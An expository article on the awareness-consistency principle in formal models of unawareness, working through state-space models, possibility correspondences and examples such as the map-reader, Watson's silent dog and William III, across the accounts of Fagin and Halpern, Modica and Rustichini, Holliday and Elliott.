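# Does knowing an event require being aware of it? The awareness-consistency principle in formal models of unawareness

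## Events, knowledge and unawareness in formal models

The awareness-consistency principle is the claim that anyone who knows an event is aware of it. It belongs to the theory of unawareness, a part of epistemic logic (the formal study of knowledge and belief) that computer scientists and economists have worked on since the late 1980s. According to Schipper's *Awareness* (2014), the computer scientists mainly wanted logics for people and machines with limited reasoning ability. The economists wanted to describe agents who reason without mistakes but lack some concepts. Their interest was partly practical, since parties to a contract cannot write a clause for a contingency none of them foresees.

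A case adapted from *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott 2018) shows why it is hard to say whether knowing something requires being aware of it. Someone has studied a map of Australia and knows that Sydney is on the coast, but she has never seen or heard of a kangaroo and has no concept of one. What she knows entails that Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York, because an "or" sentence is true whenever one side of it is. Yet she cannot frame that thought, however good her logic, and it seems wrong to say she knows it.

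Elliott compares what the unaware agent lacks to a symbol missing from the key of a mental map. A map with no kangaroo symbols drawn on it depicts a country without kangaroos if its key includes such a symbol, but otherwise it depicts nothing about kangaroos.

### Unawareness, uncertainty and probability zero

A person who is uncertain whether there are kangaroos at Cape York has thought of the question but does not know the answer, whereas the map-reader has never thought of it. Schipper distinguishes lacking information from lacking a conception, and illustrates the difference with the sale of a firm. The owner knows that the firm might face a lawsuit but not whether it will, while the prospective buyer has never thought of the lawsuit. Neither knows that the lawsuit will come, but only the owner is uncertain about it.

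Being unaware of the lawsuit differs from giving it probability zero. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, uses three contracts to show that choices can reveal the difference. Contract 1 makes the buyer liable for the lawsuit, and contract 2 makes the seller liable. Contract 3 also makes the seller liable, but the buyer pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit has no reason to prefer contract 2 to contract 1, but she has a good reason to prefer contract 2 to contract 3, because she expects to pay more under contract 3. A buyer who is unaware of the lawsuit overlooks all three clauses and is indifferent among the contracts. No probability assignment explains that indifference, because "lawsuit" and "no lawsuit" cannot both have probability zero.

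In everyday English, "I was aware of the red light" usually means that I knew the light was red. Elliott therefore distinguishes being aware *that* something is so, which is just knowing a truth, from being aware *of* a proposition, which is having it in mind or being in a position to. The principle concerns awareness-of, because if it concerned awareness-that, it would be the empty claim that whoever knows an event knows it. Authors differ over whether awareness-of requires attention, possession of the right concepts, or something else.

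### A model with four states

We can model the map-reader formally using only two yes-or-no questions about the world. A state is a way things could be, so the two questions give four states.

| State | Is Sydney on the coast? | Are there kangaroos at Cape York? | States she considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1, 2 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1, 2 |
| 3 | no | yes | 3, 4 |
| 4 | no | no | 3, 4 |

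An event is a set of states, the ones in which it holds. "Sydney is on the coast" is the event S = {1, 2}, and "there are kangaroos at Cape York" is C = {1, 3}. "Not" corresponds to complement, "and" to intersection, and "or" to union, so "Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York" is S ∪ C = {1, 2, 3}. The set of all four states, Ω, is the trivial event, which holds whatever happens, and every tautology expresses it. Four states yield sixteen events, counting Ω and the empty set ∅.

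The last column of the table is a *possibility correspondence*. This is a function P that assigns to each state the set of states the agent considers possible when that state obtains. Her map tells her whether Sydney is on the coast and tells her nothing about kangaroos, so P(1) = P(2) = {1, 2} and P(3) = P(4) = {3, 4}. The usual rule for knowledge, which Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, also adopts, is that the agent knows E at a state ω when P(ω) ⊆ E. In words, E holds in every state she considers possible. Collecting the states where she knows E gives a new event:

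K(E) = {ω ∈ Ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

In the table, K(S) = {1, 2}, so the map-reader knows that Sydney is on the coast whenever it is. K(C) = ∅, so she never knows that there are kangaroos at Cape York. But K(S ∪ C) = {1, 2}, because {1, 2} is a subset of {1, 2, 3}. So by the usual rule, she knows that Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York.

Three properties of knowledge follow quickly from the rule, the last of them with some help:

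- **Necessitation**, K(Ω) = Ω. The agent always knows the trivial event, because every P(ω) is a subset of Ω.
- **Monotonicity**, if E ⊆ F then K(E) ⊆ K(F). Whoever knows an event knows every event it entails, because a set that fits inside E also fits inside anything larger than E.
- **Factivity**, K(E) ⊆ E. What the agent knows is true. This needs an assumption about P, that ω always belongs to P(ω), so that the agent never rules out the actual state. Geanakoplos calls such an agent "nondeluded".

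If an agent knows E at ω exactly when P(ω) ⊆ E, then necessitation and monotonicity hold for every possibility correspondence P, however badly the agent processes her information. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) objects to necessitation as an ad hoc primitive because it is independent of the other axioms of epistemic logic. That is a fair complaint against a theorist who begins with a bare operator K and then lists axioms for it. But for a theorist who begins with P, necessitation follows from the rule that defines knowledge, so a critic of necessitation should question that rule.

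Since K(E) is itself an event, K can apply to it too. *Positive introspection* is the condition K(E) ⊆ K(K(E)), meaning that whoever knows an event knows that she knows it. *Negative introspection* is the condition ¬K(E) ⊆ K(¬K(E)), meaning that whoever does not know an event knows that she does not know it. Both hold when P is *partitional*, meaning that it divides Ω into separate cells, as in the table, where the cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

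The table is most plainly wrong about the map-reader on negative introspection. She never knows C, so ¬K(C) = Ω, and by necessitation K(¬K(C)) = Ω. In every state she knows that she does not know that there are kangaroos at Cape York. That would be right for someone who has heard of kangaroos but has no idea where they live. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini 1998) gives a more everyday example, taken from the experience of the economist Oliver Hart. A man contracts to have a house built and fails to foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wants it. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini think it "absurd" to add that he knows that he does not know. Several economists had already concluded that a model of unawareness needs a P that is not partitional.

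### Watson and the dog

Their stock illustration comes from Arthur Conan Doyle. A horse has disappeared from its stable and its keeper is dead. Sherlock Holmes draws attention to what the dog did in the night-time, hears in reply that the dog did nothing, and answers that this was the curious incident. In the version that the literature tells, Holmes reasons that an intruder would have made the dog bark, and that since it did not bark there was no intruder. Watson has the same evidence and concludes nothing, because it does not occur to him that silence could be evidence. Geanakoplos used the story in a working paper of 1989, which reached print only in 2021, and Rustichini and Modica, in *Awareness and Partitional Informational Structures*, took over the barking dog for their own opening example. (The man who talks to Holmes in the original is in fact a Scotland Yard detective, Inspector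 Gregory, as Fritz and Lederman note in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016). Watson has kept the part anyway.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Example of a Nonpartitional Knowledge function* gives a model with only two states. Let *i* be the state with an intruder and *n* the state without one. In *i* the dog barks and Watson realises that someone broke in, so P(i) = {i}. In *n* nothing happens and Watson infers nothing from this, so P(n) = {i, n}. The two sets overlap without being equal, so P is not partitional. Because *i* is the only state in which Watson knows that there was an intruder, ¬K({i}) = {n}. To know in *n* that he lacks this knowledge, he would have to rule out *i*, which he cannot do. So in *n* he does not know that there was an intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it.

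It is less clear that this amounts to unawareness. Nobody in the story is in the map-reader's position. Geanakoplos uses the same two-state structure to model scientists who fail to notice that gamma rays are missing, a gambler who shuts out bad news about a favourite horse, and someone who has found no proof of a proposition and cannot tell whether it is false. *Unawareness of Theorems* describes Watson as unaware of the theorem that no barking implies no intruder. Fritz and Lederman describe Gregory as inattentive, since he has every concept he needs to think about a silent dog.

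The calculation also gives different results for "intruder" and "no intruder". Watson never knows that there was no intruder, so K({n}) = ∅ and ¬K({n}) = Ω, which he always knows. In *n*, then, he knows that he does not know there was *no* intruder, but he does not know that he does not know there was *one*. If unawareness were simply the failure of negative introspection, Watson would be unaware of "intruder" and aware of "no intruder". Dekel and colleagues found the same imbalance in an enlarged version of the story, with a cat that howls at canine intruders, and blamed the definition, arguing that two levels of ignorance are too few to show that Watson is unaware of anything.

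### Awareness as a separate operator

The alternative is to represent awareness directly instead of deriving it from P. Let A(E) be the set of states in which the agent is aware of E, and let U(E), its complement, be the set of states in which she is unaware of E. A *standard state-space model*, as Fritz and Lederman define it, consists of a set of states with one function on events for knowledge and another for awareness. Both functions take sets of states as inputs, so if two sentences are true in the same states, the agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither, even if they are worded differently.

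Many theorists require A to satisfy *symmetry*, A(E) = A(¬E), which means that an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its negation. In Schipper's example, anyone who can think that the mould *Penicillium rubens* has antibiotic properties can also think that it has none. Elliott adds that having a concept involves being able to tell what falls under it from what does not, and that a map that can show Sydney on the coast can also show it inland. Symmetry distinguishes awareness from knowledge, since nobody can know both an event and its negation. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of symmetry but doubt that it is essential to unawareness, and they do not use it in their proofs.

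For the map-reader, a natural choice that respects symmetry is to make her aware of S, ¬S, Ω and ∅ in every state, and unaware of the other twelve events. Some readers will already dislike that in the model she is aware of the event expressed by "There are kangaroos at Cape York or there are not". The sentence is true in all four states, so that event is Ω.

In this notation the awareness-consistency principle is

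K(E) ⊆ A(E), for every event E.

Hardly anyone uses the label "awareness-consistency principle". Schipper lists the principle as "Knowledge implies Awareness" (KA). In Dekel and colleagues, it is the first half of an axiom called Plausibility, under which an agent who is unaware of an event E neither knows E nor knows that she does not know it. Elliott splits the axiom in two and calls the first half PLAa.

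The principle is appealing because knowing an event, believing it, doubting it and suspending judgement on it are all ways of taking a stand on a question. Elliott holds that each requires at least the capacity to entertain the event. He calls the principle analytic of "awareness", as he uses the word, if anything is. Dekel and colleagues think it obviously necessary, and support it with little more than a rhetorical question about how someone unaware of an event could know it to be true. Newer work on the definition of knowledge tends to keep the principle. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), for example, denies that being aware of something one's information entails is enough for knowing it explicitly, but still treats awareness as necessary. The main dissenters are Fritz and Lederman, who reject the principle when awareness means attention.

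The four-state model still violates the awareness-consistency principle. In states 1 and 2 the map-reader knows S ∪ C, by the rule for P, but S ∪ C is among the twelve events of which she is unaware. One could revise the rule for knowledge, or say that she is aware of S ∪ C after all. The second reply would also apply to many other events, because by monotonicity she knows everything that S entails, and by the principle she would be aware of all of it, including events about kangaroos. A different argument starts from necessitation. She knows Ω, so she is aware of Ω, and if being aware of a tautology means being aware of whatever it mentions, there is nothing she is unaware of. Dekel and colleagues prove a similar result from Plausibility and two assumptions about what agents can know of their own unawareness.

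## What "aware" means, and whether knowledge requires it in each sense

The four-state model violates the awareness-consistency principle. This is a defect only if the principle is true, which depends on what "aware" means. According to Elliott, the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, whose 1988 paper started the field, left the word ambiguous on purpose. He finds four senses in their discussion. Fritz and Lederman distinguish three, and the two lists mostly match.

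| Name in the list of four | What it takes to be aware of something | Nearest match in the list of three |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainability | being able to entertain the possibility | having the concepts to conceive of it |
| Attentional | consciously attending to it | attending to it |
| Deliberative | having considered it in one's reasoning | none, though attending comes closest |
| Derivability | being able to derive it within a given time | being able to process it |

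The match in the last row is rough. Someone whose beliefs are all true can derive that 91 is divisible by 7 but cannot derive that it is not, so derivability violates symmetry. Fagin and Halpern describe processing a sentence as computing, within some limit of time or memory, whether it is true. Anyone who can do that for a sentence can generally do it for its negation, so processing roughly satisfies symmetry.

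### Attending and having considered

Fritz and Lederman think the principle is false if being aware of something means attending to it. Their readers know that there are more than four stars in the universe, but probably none of them was attending to how many stars there are until the example came up. Similarly, in the silent dog case, Inspector Gregory's prompt reply to Holmes shows that he already knew the dog had done nothing, although he was not attending to this until Holmes brought it up.

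The stars example also counts against the principle in the deliberative sense. Most people who know that there are more than four stars have never asked themselves whether there are. Elliott likewise sees no strong reason to accept the principle for either attention or deliberation without very strong idealising assumptions about what agents can do.

Some examples seem to support the deliberative version. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek describes Emma, who thinks that her car keys are nowhere in the house. Hoek is inclined to say that she does not believe they are absent from the second drawer of the cabinet by the front door, because she may not have considered that drawer. Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, discusses a case from Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), in which an absent-minded detective believes that the butler did it and overlooks the chauffeur.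 If the detective thought of the chauffeur, he might change his mind about the butler, so it is awkward to say he believes that the chauffeur is innocent.

These cases make it plausible that failing to consider something can stop a person from believing it. But the deliberative principle makes the stronger claim that nobody ever knows what she has not considered, and the stars are a counterexample. The difference seems to be that the question about the stars would not unsettle anyone, while the question about the chauffeur might lead the detective to investigate further. Knowledge plausibly requires that a person would keep her view if she considered the question, and this can be true even if she never has.

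If "aware" means paying attention, the principle can be made true by definition, by using "knows" only for explicit knowledge, the part of what someone's information entails that she is aware of. In the ordinary sense of "know", people still know about the stars when they aren't paying attention to them.

### Processing sentences

The principle K(E) ⊆ A(E) applies A to events, but Fritz and Lederman treat processing as a relation to sentences, because part of processing a sentence is finding out what it means. They imagine giving Gregory an extremely complicated tautology built only from "not", "and" and "the dog did nothing in the night-time". He has every concept in it but might well be unable to process it. He would have no trouble processing "the dog did nothing in the night-time or it did something". In a standard model both sentences express the trivial event Ω, so if awareness meant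 processing and applied to events, Gregory would be both aware and unaware of Ω.

The principle is false if it is restated for sentences, so that whoever knows what a sentence expresses can process that sentence. Gregory can know that the dog did nothing without being able to process a Hungarian sentence that means the same. It is more plausible that whoever knows something can process *some* sentence that expresses it. But for anyone who thinks in sentences, being able to process such a sentence is close to having the concepts.

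Whether knowledge requires derivability depends on the time allowed. A man who needs all afternoon to recall his first teacher's name arguably knew it at lunch, though he could not have produced it within ten minutes. Being able to derive something also does not amount to believing it. Another of Hoek's characters, Joe, believes that a box holds exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs each. He could easily work out that there are 156 eggs, but it does not follow that he believes this before he multiplies.

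### Having the concepts

Elliott uses "aware" in the entertainability sense. He stipulates that to be unaware of a proposition is to lack the basic representational resources required to entertain it or to have any other epistemic attitude towards it. Knowledge is one of those attitudes, so his definition makes the principle analytic.

The requirement is easy to meet. A sentence might begin "Iggy believes that Jiggy believes that Iggy believes that" and continue this way almost endlessly. Iggy is aware of what it expresses if he can represent himself, Jiggy, the belief relation and whatever the final clause describes, even if thinking the whole thought would take more neurons than fit in a human skull. According to Fritz and Lederman, a person is unaware of an event in this sense only if she cannot think of it with any of her concepts, whatever she attends to, and does not understand the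 words for it in any language.

Elliott calls this the weakest of his four senses, because nobody can attend to a possibility, consider it or derive it without being able to entertain it. What someone can entertain in principle therefore limits her awareness in the other senses, and that limit depends on which concepts she has, not on how well she reasons. The conceptual version of the principle is likewise the weakest version. If knowledge required attention, it would also require the concepts, since attention does. But knowledge could require the concepts without requiring attention, so the example of the stars doesn't count against the conceptual version.

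Epistemologists who classify kinds of ignorance call conceptual unawareness "complete ignorance", the condition of someone who cannot grasp or entertain a truth. It is one of six kinds of ignorance that *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) takes from the philosopher Rik Peels. On what the paper calls the Standard View, to be ignorant of something is not to know it. Anyone who holds that view and counts complete ignorance as ignorance therefore accepts the conceptual version of the principle, at least for truths.

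But a principle that is true by definition cannot settle which resources a given piece of knowledge requires. Although Elliott's definition guarantees that the map-reader is aware of everything she knows, we need a separate argument to show that knowing "Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York" requires a concept of kangaroos. The best-known test case for this is an example about a king.

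### William III and nuclear war

Stalnaker also gives the case of William III of England, who believed that he could avoid a war with France. Avoiding war entails avoiding nuclear war. But according to Hoek, William intuitively did not believe that he could avoid a nuclear war with France, because he lacked the concept of nuclear war.

To model the case, we can drop the "could" and suppose that William knows there will be no war at all. The model has three states: peace, conventional war and nuclear war. William considers only peace possible. The event that there will be no nuclear war is {peace, conventional war}, which contains peace, so by the usual rule he knows that there will be no nuclear war. He is in the same position as the map-reader, because "no nuclear war" amounts to "peace or a conventional war", and he has no means of telling conventional wars from nuclear ones.

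Whether this result is wrong depends on what belief is. Stalnaker opposed the idea that a mind stores its beliefs like sentences. *stalnaker comment paper* (2008), a blog's reconstruction of his argument, describes a belief state as a set of possible worlds. A person believes that P if P is true in every world in that set. People can have beliefs of this kind by default, without any imagination. William's belief state contains no worlds with wars, so it contains none with nuclear wars, and he therefore believes that there will be no nuclear war.

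Elliott describes another picture of belief, which he says is particularly common among philosophers who identify propositions with sets of possible worlds. On this picture, believing something means dividing the possibilities into those where it is true and those where it is false, and ruling out the false ones. William ruled out all wars together, without ever separating nuclear wars from the rest, so he has no belief about nuclear war in particular. Both pictures use the same sets of worlds, but only this one requires the believer to be able to draw the relevant distinction.

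If the default picture is right, William can believe that there will be no nuclear war without having the concept. On Elliott's definition, he would then count as aware of the event, since he would lack nothing that the belief requires. The principle would survive, but it would give no reason to deny that William has the belief. The better objection to the default picture is that William could not use the supposed belief. Elliott says that such information is "completely invisible" to the agent for all rational purposes, including reasoning and deciding what to do. For example, however sure William was of peace, he could not have offered the French a clause banning nuclear weapons.

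Kubyshkina and Petrolo draw a stronger conclusion from the example. Let *p* be "England can avoid war with France" and *q* be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". William is not ignorant of *p*, but they argue that he is ignorant of "*q* or not *q*" because he has no concept of nuclear war, and so he is also ignorant of "*p*, and *q* or not *q*". That conjunction is logically equivalent to *p*. They conclude that a person can be ignorant of one proposition but not of another that is true in exactly the same possible worlds. They allow that William might recognise "*q* or not *q*" as true if someone showed him the formula, but he is in no position to begin the reasoning that leads to it.

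Their conclusion requires giving up standard state-space models, whereas Hoek's verdict on William does not. "No war" and "no nuclear war" are different events, {peace} and {peace, conventional war}, so a standard model can let William know the first without knowing the second if it drops the usual rule for knowledge. But *p* and "*p*, and *q* or not *q*" hold in the same states, so they express the same event, and William cannot know one without knowing the other. Elliott similarly argues that someone who counts all tautologies as one proposition under many descriptions still has to explain unawareness, because it is not plausible that the map-reader in his example believes the sentence about Sydney and the kangaroos under any description.

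William may have been able to think of the event after all. Elliott points out that anyone with a few general concepts and the ability to represent distances, directions and times can single out almost anything in the actual world under some description. William could surely have thought "there will be no war with weapons unknown in my day". In the three-state model, that sentence is true in peace and in conventional war, the same two states as "there will be no nuclear war". If awareness depends only on the event, and not on how it is described, he was aware of it all along. In a richer model that included wars fought with tanks, the two sentences would be true in different states. But the fewer distinctions a model draws among states, the more easily someone who lacks a concept can pick out by chance an event that others use the concept to describe. Elliott worries that on some theories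 of content, awareness is so easy to have that it hardly matters.

Mandelkern considers the view that a belief report has a truth value only if the believer is aware of what the report is about. If William is unaware of nuclear war, "William believes he will not fight a nuclear war" would then be neither true nor false. He notes that some people intuitively judge it false. A standard state-space model cannot represent a report that is neither true nor false, because each state either belongs to K(E) or does not.

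We can also make the report false by adapting the philosopher Seth Yalcin's theory that people hold beliefs relative to questions. Relative to "war or no war?", William's belief state rules out war, but relative to "nuclear war or no nuclear war?" it leaves nuclear war open. This seems wrong as an account of unawareness, because it describes William as undecided about nuclear war, like the firm's owner who wonders whether there will be a lawsuit, when he was more like the buyer who had never thought of one.

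Hoek's own theory also treats the contents of beliefs as answers to specific questions. According to the theory, a person who lacks a concept cannot ask certain new questions. Kipper (2024) objects in *Idle Questions* that Hoek's account faces problems very similar to those it is meant to solve, and that it ties belief too rigidly to action.

### Animals and small children

A dog can apparently know that its bowl is empty, and a small child can know that her mother is in the next room, though neither understands much about what knowledge is. This is compatible with the principle, which requires an agent to be aware of the event it knows but not of its own knowledge. Elliott allows for such cases when he says that an animal might have beliefs and other attitudes without having any notion of them.

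Adding positive introspection, K(E) ⊆ K(K(E)), creates a problem. Together with the principle, it implies K(E) ⊆ A(K(E)), so anyone who knows an event is also aware of knowing it. If that awareness requires a concept of knowledge, a dog that knows an event must have that concept. Elliott therefore regards introspection axioms as even less plausible for agents with limited awareness than for other agents.

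It is harder to say whether the dog has a concept of an empty bowl. If only speakers of a language have concepts, then either the dog knows nothing or the principle is false when "aware" means having the concepts. Elliott requires only the ability to tell what falls under a concept from what does not, and a dog that can tell empty bowls from full ones meets this requirement. William cannot tell nuclear wars from other wars, so we can count the dog as aware without counting him as aware too.

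### Maps and sentences

The word "concept" suggests that thinking resembles writing. Elliott begins with a deliberately naive version of this picture, in which Iggy's concepts are word-like symbols in his head that he can combine into sentences. Iggy is aware of a proposition if he has the symbols to compose some sentence that means it. On this picture the principle is obvious, because he cannot believe a proposition that he lacks the symbols to express.

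Elliott does not think minds work this way. It is doubtful that every belief has its own sentence in the head, and the picture makes logical vocabulary look optional. Someone who lacked symbols for "and" and "not" might be able to entertain two propositions but not their conjunction or the negation of either.

A map avoids this oddity. If it shows Sydney north-east of both Melbourne and Canberra, it shows both facts together, with no symbol for "and". If an X marks where the treasure is, the map also shows that the treasure is not in the places without an X.

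Elliott's requirement applies to maps as well as sentences. To be aware of an event, a person must have the resources to distinguish its holding from its not holding. William's beliefs about the coming years can be thought of as a map with no wars on it. The map entails that there will be no nuclear war, which may seem to support the default picture of belief. But it has only one symbol for war, so William could redraw it to show a war with France but not to show a nuclear war as opposed to some other kind.

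The formal arguments about unawareness are best read as being about this conceptual version of the principle. Elliott observes that many of the conditions theorists impose on awareness, including symmetry, fit entertainability much better than they fit the other senses. So in K(E) ⊆ A(E), E is an event, not a sentence, and A(E) is the set of states in which the agent has the representational resources to entertain E, whether or not she ever does.

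## Three ways to build the principle into a model, and a model that leaves it out

Theorists have tried both ways of removing the violation in the four-state model. Some change K so that the map-reader no longer knows S ∪ C, the event that Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York. Others change A so that she is aware of that event. Elliott keeps knowledge and awareness separate and links them with an axiom, while Fritz and Lederman leave the principle out.

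### Knowledge as information plus awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, presented a logic in which, roughly, people must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. Their longer 1988 paper makes this a matter of definition. Each state in their models specifies which sentences the agent is aware of and which states she considers possible. She *implicitly* knows a sentence if it is true in every state she considers possible, and *explicitly* knows it if she is also aware of it. As Elliott notes, Fagin and Halpern place no particular restrictions on which sentences an agent is aware of, so she can be aware of "it is cold and wet" without being aware of "it is wet and cold".

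The definition also works for events, as in Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*. Let L(E) be the set of states in which the agent knows E by the usual rule, which now counts only as implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is then

K(E) = L(E) ∩ A(E).

The awareness-consistency principle now holds for any A, because the intersection of two sets is a subset of each. For the map-reader, L(S ∪ C) = {1, 2} as before, but A(S ∪ C) = ∅, so K(S ∪ C) = ∅. She still knows that Sydney is on the coast, since she is aware of S in every state.

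An agent may be unable to use her implicit knowledge. Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, think that Fagin and Halpern's models make most sense as tools for an outside observer, such as the designer of a computer system who reasons about what its parts know. Holliday explains implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if she were aware of it. That fits the map-reader well, because once she learns what a kangaroo is, she needs no further information about Australia to know that Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York.

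In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, the logicians Yudai Kubono and Satoshi Tojo argue that becoming aware of something one implicitly knows is not always enough to know it explicitly. They imagine two students in a geometry exam that asks whether an angle, x, is 30 degrees. One way to find out is to notice that x is one of two angles opposite equal sides of a triangle, so the two angles are equal. By the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two remote interior angles, they add up to 60 degrees, so each is 30 degrees.

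Student *a* is aware of all of this. Student *b* implicitly knows the theorem about exterior angles but is not aware of it, so she never works out the 60 degrees and cannot answer. But implicit knowledge includes everything that follows from it, so she implicitly knows that x is 30 degrees. She is also aware of the proposition that x is 30 degrees, which is what the exam asks about. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore explicitly knows the answer.

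To repair the definition, Kubono and Tojo take account of two ways in which an agent can fail to tell states apart. She may lack the information to rule one of them out, or the two may differ only in propositions of which she is unaware. Their model of the exam has three states:

- In *w*, the actual state, the two angles add up to 60 degrees and x is 30 degrees.
- In *v*, the two angles do not add up to 60 degrees, but x is still 30 degrees.
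- In *u*, x is not 30 degrees.

State *v* is geometrically impossible, but Kubono and Tojo do not build the theorems of geometry into their logic. Student *b*'s information rules out every state but *w*, which is why she implicitly knows the answer. But *w* and *v* differ only in whether the angles add up to 60 degrees, a proposition of which she is unaware, so they look the same to her. In *v*, her information would not rule out *u*. This creates a chain from *w* through *v* to *u*. On the revised definition, an agent explicitly knows something if she is aware of it and it is true in every state reached by such chains, of any length. Student *b* does not explicitly know that x is 30 degrees, because that is false in *u*. Student *a* does, because she can tell *w* from *v*, so no chain leads her from *w* to another state.

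The revision leaves the awareness-consistency principle alone, since explicit knowledge still requires awareness.

The objection also may not apply when being aware of something means having the concepts for it. Student *b* presumably understands "these two angles add up to 60 degrees" and lacks only the theorem that would lead her to think of it. Suppose instead that she lacked a concept, and that her implicit knowledge contained only what follows from her explicit knowledge. In propositional logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises always has a proof that uses nothing beyond what appears in the premises and the conclusion. So if she could entertain the premises and the conclusion, she would never need the missing concept to get from one to the other. The exam is a problem for Fagin and Halpern's definition because student *b*'s implicit knowledge contains a theorem that does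 not follow from anything she explicitly knows.

### Awareness as knowledge or known ignorance

Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, define awareness instead. Someone who is aware of the possibility of rain may be certain whether it is raining, or she may be consciously uncertain, which means that she does not know and knows that she does not. Someone who is unaware of it does not know that it is raining, does not know that she does not know, and so on at every level. Modica and Rustichini work with sentences, but in the notation for events their definition is

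A(E) = K(E) ∪ K(¬K(E)).

The principle follows because K(E) is one of the two sets on the right. Modica and Rustichini contrast this approach with Fagin and Halpern's, which adds a second operator for awareness and gives it the desired properties by definition. Modica and Rustichini have only a knowledge operator, so they have to prove the properties of awareness, such as that whoever is aware of something knows that she is aware of it.

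If we apply the definition to the map-reader with the usual rule for knowledge, she is aware of every event. In every state she knows that she does not know C, so A(C) = Ω, and the same result holds for every other event because her model satisfies negative introspection. The model now satisfies the awareness-consistency principle, but only because it no longer represents any unawareness.

Giving up negative introspection is not enough to avoid this. In 1994, Modica and Rustichini considered a standard logic with positive but not negative introspection, and proved that adding symmetry brings negative introspection back. Without symmetry, an agent can, like Watson, be unaware of "intruder" but aware of "no intruder". Their 1999 paper therefore limits the agent's reasoning. When a sentence she knows implies another, she automatically knows the other only if the two contain the same atomic sentences.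 Knowing that Sydney is on the coast no longer gives the map-reader any knowledge about kangaroos. The models for this logic have several state spaces, one for each set of atomic sentences she might be aware of.

The definition is an equation, so it makes two claims:

- **K(E) ∪ K(¬K(E)) ⊆ A(E).** Whoever knows an event, or knows that she does not know it, is aware of it. This is Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's Plausibility axiom, and its first half is the awareness-consistency principle.
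- **A(E) ⊆ K(E) ∪ K(¬K(E)).** Whoever is aware of an event either knows it or knows that she does not know it. Holliday calls this Converse Plausibility.

The awareness-consistency principle does not depend on Converse Plausibility, and there is a good argument against the latter.

### The overconfident investor

Holliday imagines a man who is thinking of investing in a firm. He believes, and believes he knows, that the firm is profitable, but it is losing money and hiding the losses by fraud. Let E be the event that the firm is profitable. The investor does not know E, because E is false. He also does not know that he does not know E, since he believes that he does know it, and nobody believes what he knows to be false. He is therefore unaware of E by Modica and Rustichini's definition, even though he obviously has the firm's profitability in mind.

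The result is worse if we add that belief requires awareness, because the investor is unaware of E and so cannot believe it, which makes overconfidence impossible. Holliday also considers a strong notion of belief, on which anyone who believes something also believes that they know it. With that notion, the definition would rule out all false beliefs.

The definition also obscures the more interesting possibility that the investor is unaware of the fraud. The fraud may be so sophisticated that it never occurred to him, and if it did, he might realise that none of his checks had ruled it out. In Holliday's model, the investor is aware of profitability, falsely believes in it, and is unaware of fraud. Holliday suggests that experiments could in principle measure how often people's false beliefs come with this sort of unawareness rather than with bad reasoning or misleading evidence.

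Modica and Rustichini recognised that defining awareness in terms of belief might give different results, but left the question open. Such a definition would be A(E) = B(E) ∪ B(¬B(E)), where B(E) is the set of states in which the agent believes E. The investor is then aware of the firm's profitability, because he believes the firm is profitable. But people can be wrong about their own beliefs. Someone might think she believes in an afterlife when she does not. She neither believes in it nor believes that she doesn't believe in it, so by this definition she is unaware of it.

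Holliday has another argument against the belief version, which applies even to people who are never wrong about what they believe. Take the event that a nuclear weapon will end the war but we do not believe that one will. A rational person cannot believe this about herself, because believing the first part would make the second part false. So "we do not believe it" holds in every state, which makes it the trivial event Ω. Everyone in such a model believes Ω, and therefore believes that they do not believe the event about nuclear weapons. By the definition, this makes everyone aware of that event, although many people at the beginning of the Second World War had no idea of nuclear weapons. The argument counts against the claim that believing one does not believe something requires being aware of it, but not against the claim that belief itself requires awareness.

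### Why knowledge and belief do not determine awareness

Holliday proves that no definition, however complicated, avoids these problems, at least if events are coarse-grained. The proof compares two models with the same knowledge and belief but different awareness.

Consider two models with the same two states, one in which a dog barks and one in which it doesn't. In both models the agent has no information about the dog, so she considers both states possible whichever state she is in. In the first model she is aware only of Ω and ∅, and in the second she is aware of all four events. (Holliday's own models also contain a partial state that leaves open whether the dog barks, but the argument works without it.) If knowledge is information plus awareness, and belief works the same way, then in both models she always knows and believes Ω and never knows or believes any other event. K and B are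 therefore the same functions in the two models. Any definition of awareness in terms of K, B and operations on events would give the same A in both, but she is aware of the event "the dog barks" only in the second.

Neither agent ever knows that the dog barked, so in both models the event that she does not know it is Ω, and both agents know Ω. Only the agent who is aware of the barking can tell herself that she does not know whether the dog barked. To describe this as a difference in knowledge, one has to distinguish between events that hold in exactly the same states.

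Models with several state spaces do this by letting events differ in the vocabulary needed to express them. In Belardinelli and Schipper's version, an agent is aware of an event if the states she considers possible belong to a space rich enough to express it. Modica and Rustichini's equation is then a theorem, and awareness can be defined from knowledge. Holliday's proof does not apply to these models, but the investor is still a problem for them because the theorem includes Converse Plausibility.

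### The principle as an axiom

Elliott defines neither awareness nor explicit belief in terms of the other. In his models, each state ω comes with a set X(ω) of the events the agent explicitly believes and a set A(ω) of the events she can entertain. (E belongs to A(ω) exactly when ω belongs to A(E), so this is the same information in a different arrangement.) PLAa, his name for the principle, becomes the condition

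X(ω) ⊆ A(ω), for every state ω.

To represent knowledge instead of belief, we can require in addition that every event in X(ω) holds at ω.

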